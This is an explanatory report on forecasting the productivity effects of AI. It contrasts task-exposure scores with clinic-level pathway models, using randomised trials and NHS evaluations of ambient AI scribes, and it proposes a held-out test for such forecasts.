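Task scores are also available earlier than adoption data. Eloundou and colleagues published theirs in 2023, while the American survey that first measured adoption for individual tasks began in August 2025. For about two years, a government that wanted to know which of its staff might use AI had little other evidence.

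Task lists also help researchers design experiments. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot based on O\*NET's broad work activities. From each of the four categories of activities, the institute picked the activity that appears in the most occupations and designed an exercise that needed no specialist knowledge. It recruited 500 people through Prolific and randomly assigned access to a leading language model from early 2025 in half of the design. It scored the answers with AI graders that it checked against human graders.

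| Activity | Quality with AI | Time with AI | Points per minute with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes, materials or surroundings | +22% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Drafting and specifying technical devices or equipment | +23% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Organising, planning and prioritising work | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
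| Interpreting the meaning of information for others | No significant change | -42% | +102% |

Across the four activities, people with AI scored 25% more points and 61% more points per minute, but they did not finish significantly faster. *g* would be about 0 for three activities and 0.42 for the fourth, so the formula would not count the better answers in the first two.

The estimates are uncertain. If each person did one exercise, each group had only about 60 people per activity. The AI and human graders also agreed least on the planning exercise, which may have helped hide an effect there.

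The four activities appear in all 412 of Britain's occupational groups, so the results are relevant to many jobs. But an activity that every job includes can't distinguish a nurse from an accountant without data on how long each spends on it. Explaining a bus timetable and explaining a cancer diagnosis both count as "interpreting information for others", and AI may help with them to different degrees. The institute says it can't tell whether the gains would make whole occupations more productive. It plans to test more activities, and to test AI agents that work with little human input.

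### Forecasting AI note-taking from tasks

AI note-taking tools show how much the choice of unit can matter. These tools, sold as AI scribes or ambient voice technology, record a consultation and draft the clinical note or letter. Hospitals in several countries use them, and researchers have tested them in randomised trials.

In an invented outpatient clinic, one doctor sees 24 patients in an eight-hour day, in 20-minute slots. Notes and letters take five minutes of each slot, or a quarter of the day. That is at the high end of what is realistic. Health Innovation West Midlands, which helps the NHS adopt new technology, says on its page *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* that record-keeping and administration take up to a quarter of a clinician's day.

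A task-based forecaster would give note-writing the highest exposure score and assume that AI halves the time it takes. That would save 2.5 minutes per patient, or 60 minutes a day. Each patient would then need 17.5 minutes, so the doctor could see 27 patients a day instead of 24.

In a simulation with primary care clinicians, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took 36.3% of a visit without AI and 11.2% with it. Time spent on documentation fell by more than half (69%), but the visits as a whole were not significantly shorter.

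### Forecasting it from the clinic

A forecaster who starts from the clinic has to ask what happens before, during and after the AI writes its draft.

Hospitals have to assess a tool's clinical safety and its handling of patient data, according to Healthcare Management's *Ambient voice technologies*. These checks took a lot of time at each site in the NHS's main evaluation, and clinicians could not start using the tool until the checks were complete. If the checks take three months, the clinic loses a quarter of the first year's saving.

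Doctors may not use the tool for every patient, and some patients refuse it. Suppose doctors use it in a third of visits, or eight a day, which is about the rate in the first large randomised trial, described below.

NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* treats the tool's output as a draft that someone has to review. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, found that they spent noticeable time tidying the drafts for the patient record. Suppose the draft saves four of the five minutes of writing, but checking it takes 1.5 minutes. If the tool has no link to the patient record, copying the note across takes another minute. The net saving is then 1.5 minutes per use, or 12 minutes a day at eight uses.

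The last step is scheduling. Saving twelve minutes, a minute and a half at a time, does not free a 20-minute slot. The doctor may finish on time more often, but the clinic sees no more patients unless managers change how they book appointments.

| | Forecast from tasks | Forecast from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with the tool | 24 a day | 8 a day |
| Net time saved per use | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
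| Time saved per day | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Extra patients per day | 3 | 0 |

The two forecasts would agree if the obstacles disappeared. With a direct link to the record, the tool would save 2.5 minutes per use, and if the doctor used it for every patient, the saving would again be 60 minutes. The task forecast applies to a clinic with full use, a working link and shorter slots, which few clinics have when they start using the tool.

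### What the randomised trials found

The first large randomised trial is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), led by Paul Lukac at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or a control group with neither tool for two months from November 2024. Doctors used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell 9.5% with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2%) and a statistically insignificant 1.7% with DAX.

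The 9.5% is an average over all visits, including those without the tool. If the whole effect came from the visits with it, Nabla cut writing time in those visits by about 32%. That is well short of one half and close to the 28% per patient in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, an observational study of more than 10,000 visits.

The effect is small when measured in minutes. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that Nabla users' average time per note fell by 41 seconds, against 18 seconds in what appears to be the control group. That 23-second difference would save the hypothetical clinic about nine minutes a day. The researchers point out in UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* that the trial took place at a single academic centre over a short period. Clinicians may also get faster with practice.

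A larger study, summarised in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, tests whether such results hold elsewhere. Over more than two years, Lisa Rotenstein and co-authors compared about 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five American centres with 6,770 who did not. The adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a fall of 10%. Only 32% of them used the tool in more than half of their visits.

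The task forecast of 60 minutes is almost four times the result, and the clinic forecast of 12 is three quarters of it. The comparison favors the clinic forecast, because its rate of use came from a trial in similar American hospitals and its minutes for checking and copying are invented. The task forecast's large overestimate is still informative, because its main cause, low use, does not appear in any task description.

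The same study gives a rough value for *k*. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that adopters in the study saw 0.49 more patients a week (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81) and spent 13.4 fewer minutes on the record system per eight scheduled hours. A clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes. If a visit lasts 20 to 30 minutes, the extra half visit would take 10 to 15 minutes, or about a quarter to three eighths of the time saved. The share would be smaller for clinicians with more scheduled hours, because they would save more time.

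Forecasts of extra appointments leave out other benefits. In the UCLA trial, doctors with either tool scored better on measures of burnout and workload, though the researchers want larger trials to confirm this. If the aim is to keep doctors from leaving, a forecast of retention would be more useful.

### What happened in the NHS

Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the NHS evaluation of one tool, made by the British company Tortus, from simulation to real clinics. In the simulation, which used actors as patients, consultations were 26% shorter with the tool. In the hospital's own clinics, with 11 clinicians, they were no shorter. At five later sites, where observers timed 104 clinicians before and after they got the tool, the median consultation fell from 18.4 minutes to 16.9, or 8%. A forecast based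 on the simulation would have predicted a reduction about three times as large as even the best real-world result.

The observers' figures leave out work done after the patient left, so they miss any time saved on letters later in the day. One clinician who normally took three weeks to finish letters was completing them within days. Others found that correcting the AI's version took longer than using their own template, and several complained that the tool was not linked to the patient record.

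Results varied most in how many patients staff saw.

| Setting | Change in time | Change in patients seen per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites with observers | Consultations 8% shorter | Not reported |
| Emergency department | About half as long on notes | 13.4% more |
| Ambulance crews | 3 minutes less with patients before transport, 1 minute more after handover | 0.7% fewer |

The emergency department result is close to what the task forecast predicted for the outpatient clinic, and the clinic forecast would not have predicted it. This is probably because an emergency department has no appointment slots. A doctor who finishes a note early can go straight to the next patient, so saving even a few minutes is useful. An ambulance crew that finishes early may have to wait for the next call. The tool and the task were nearly the same in each setting, and the organisation of the work determined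 *k*.

These figures probably overstate the tool's benefit. The clinicians had volunteered, and most comparisons were between the same staff before and after they started using it, but note-writing can get faster without AI. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among users, but also from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. From a before-and-after comparison of users alone, we would have attributed the whole half-minute to the tool, although 0.3 minutes of it would probably have been saved anyway. The ambulance figures also come from only seven clinicians.

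The evaluation nevertheless includes a national forecast. The York Health Economics Consortium extrapolated results from 24 emergency clinicians at one hospital to all 11,055 emergency doctors in England, assuming that staff could reuse 80% of the time saved. It projected 9,259 extra attendances a day, worth £658 million a year.

The daily figure counts every doctor as working on the same day. In the model, each doctor works 220 days a year, so the average is about 5,600 attendances a day. The £658 million is the usual cost of treating that many patients, not money the NHS would save. The extra patients would also need nurses, beds and scanners, which faster notes don't add. The consortium warns that the results come from one hospital and may not apply elsewhere.

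Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, report on the first phase of a separate national evaluation. They found consistent evidence that the tools save time on notes, but few studies of what clinicians did with that time. They write that saving two minutes per patient does not automatically create another appointment. A hospital also can't assume that results from one product or setting will hold in its own. Pilots that rely on opinion add little here. At Oxford's hospitals, 87% of users said they saved time on administration (Digital Health, *NHS pilot of AI scripting tech reduced admin time*, 2026), but that percentage doesn't show how much time they saved.

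### Combining tasks, past rollouts and pathways

The note-taking results suggest a forecast in three parts, each based on the unit that measures it best. Task scores give the ceiling, which is the time AI could save if everyone used it and nothing got in the way. Records of similar past rollouts give the speed. A model of the pathway gives the conversion rate:

output gained by date t = ceiling × adoption by date t × adjustment for checking and copying × *k*

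Suppose a region has 20 hospitals, each with 100 doctors who run clinics like the invented one on 200 days a year. We can estimate the speed of adoption from the AI Diagnostic Fund, where 43 of 66 trusts (65%) had live tools 18 months after the planned start.

| Step | Value | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from tasks | 60 minutes per doctor per day | 400,000 |
| Hospitals live after 18 months | 65% | 260,000 |
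| Visits in which doctors use the tool | One third | 87,000 |
| Checking and copying | 1.5 of the expected 2.5 minutes saved | 52,000 |
| Time that becomes extra visits | A quarter to three eighths | 13,000 to 19,500 |

The last line, 3 to 5% of the ceiling, is the rate at month 18, not a permanent limit. If every hospital linked the tool to its records and doctors used it in every visit, the figure would be 100,000 to 150,000 hours even with the same *k*.

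The hardest part is judging which past rollouts are similar. Chest X-ray tools went through the same kind of hospital approval as note-taking tools, but they also had to be connected to image archives. A note-taking tool can run on an ordinary laptop, so it may spread faster. Health Estate Journal's *UHL-UHN announces rollout of ambient voice technology* reports that hospitals in Leicester and Northamptonshire are giving more than 10,000 clinicians access to these tools in one programme. A forecaster should use several past rollouts and report the range, and should not assume that everyone with access to a tool uses it.

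The ceiling also needs regular updating, because it rises as tools cover more tasks. One clinician in the NHS evaluation, for example, wanted software that would write the note and also order tests and complete forms after the consultation. A service can also exceed the ceiling by redesigning its work. When the Swedish hospitals dropped most second readings of mammograms, they saved all the time those readings took, whereas a standard exposure score assumes they would save half.

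Managers can raise *k* too. *Seizing a rare opportunity* (Mistry, 2026), a report for the health think tank the King's Fund, argues that note-taking tools will bring benefits only with redesigned services, staff training and strong governance. A pathway model lets a hospital compare the options before it buys, for example by calculating how many patients it could see with 18-minute slots.

### A fair test of the forecasts

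The combined method has more inputs than a task score, so it has more places to hide an error. It deserves trust only if it predicts better in places it has not seen. A fair test would have six parts:

1. **Fix the outcomes.** Every hospital measures the share of visits with the tool, minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours and patients seen per session, after 6, 12 and 24 months.
2. **Hold out whole hospitals.** Forecasters fit their models on some hospitals and predict the rest. Splitting up the doctors within a hospital would be too easy, because they share the same rules and computer systems.
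3. **Record the forecasts in advance.** Each forecaster publishes a number and an 80% range for every held-out hospital before it switches the tool on, and names the product and version.
4. **Include simple rivals.** These are the task forecast alone, the average of past rollouts and a forecast of no change.
5. **Measure what would have happened anyway.** Hospitals start in a random order, so those still waiting serve as a comparison.
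6. **Count every hospital.** One that abandons the tool stays in the results with a use of zero.

Clinical researchers already randomize the order in which participants start. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second American trial, in which researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians into three waves of 22. The same design would work with hospitals.

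To score the forecasts, researchers can compare each method's average error with that of a simple rival:

skill = 1 − (average error of the method / average error of the rival)

A skill of 1 means the forecast is perfect, 0 means it is no better than the rival, and a negative value means it is worse than the rival. The table gives an invented example using forecasts of the share of visits that use the tool after a year.

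| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 10% | 30% | 50% | |
| Task forecast with full use | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70 points |
| Average of past rollouts | 30% | 30% | 30% | 13 points |
| Combined method | 15% | 25% | 45% | 5 points |

The combined method's skill against the average of past rollouts is 1 − 5/13.3, or about 0.62. Its skill against the task forecast alone would be 0.93, but that forecast assumes full use, so almost any method would look good against it. The ranges also need a check, because if far fewer than 80% of the results fall inside the 80% ranges, the forecasters were too confident.

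The test should also be fair to task scores. Researchers could fit the scores to adoption data from the other hospitals, as the American survey researchers did, and see whether the fitted scores predict which departments use AI most. If they do as well as the combined method on held-out hospitals, studying pathways is not worth the extra work.

The NHS could run much of this test soon. Its programme on note-taking tools continues until March 2028 and, according to Health Innovation West Midlands, will give hospitals a common set of outcomes and a core dataset. Forecasters could register predictions for hospitals that have not started yet. Participation is voluntary, so the results would be less representative of hospitals that choose not to join.

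Neighbouring hospitals may also be too alike to count as separate tests. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region chose a single supplier, Heidi Healthcare. If the product makes hospitals there succeed or fail together, a forecaster who has seen the results from half of them knows a lot about the rest. Holding out a whole region would be a stricter test.

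Testing across countries is harder because measurements have to be comparable between them. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, is funding a project by two English hospital trusts and the University of Eastern Finland to compare how organisations introduce these tools and what they cost. Two countries are too few to produce a score, but researchers can use them to check whether "minutes of documentation" means the same thing in both, which they have to settle before adding a third.
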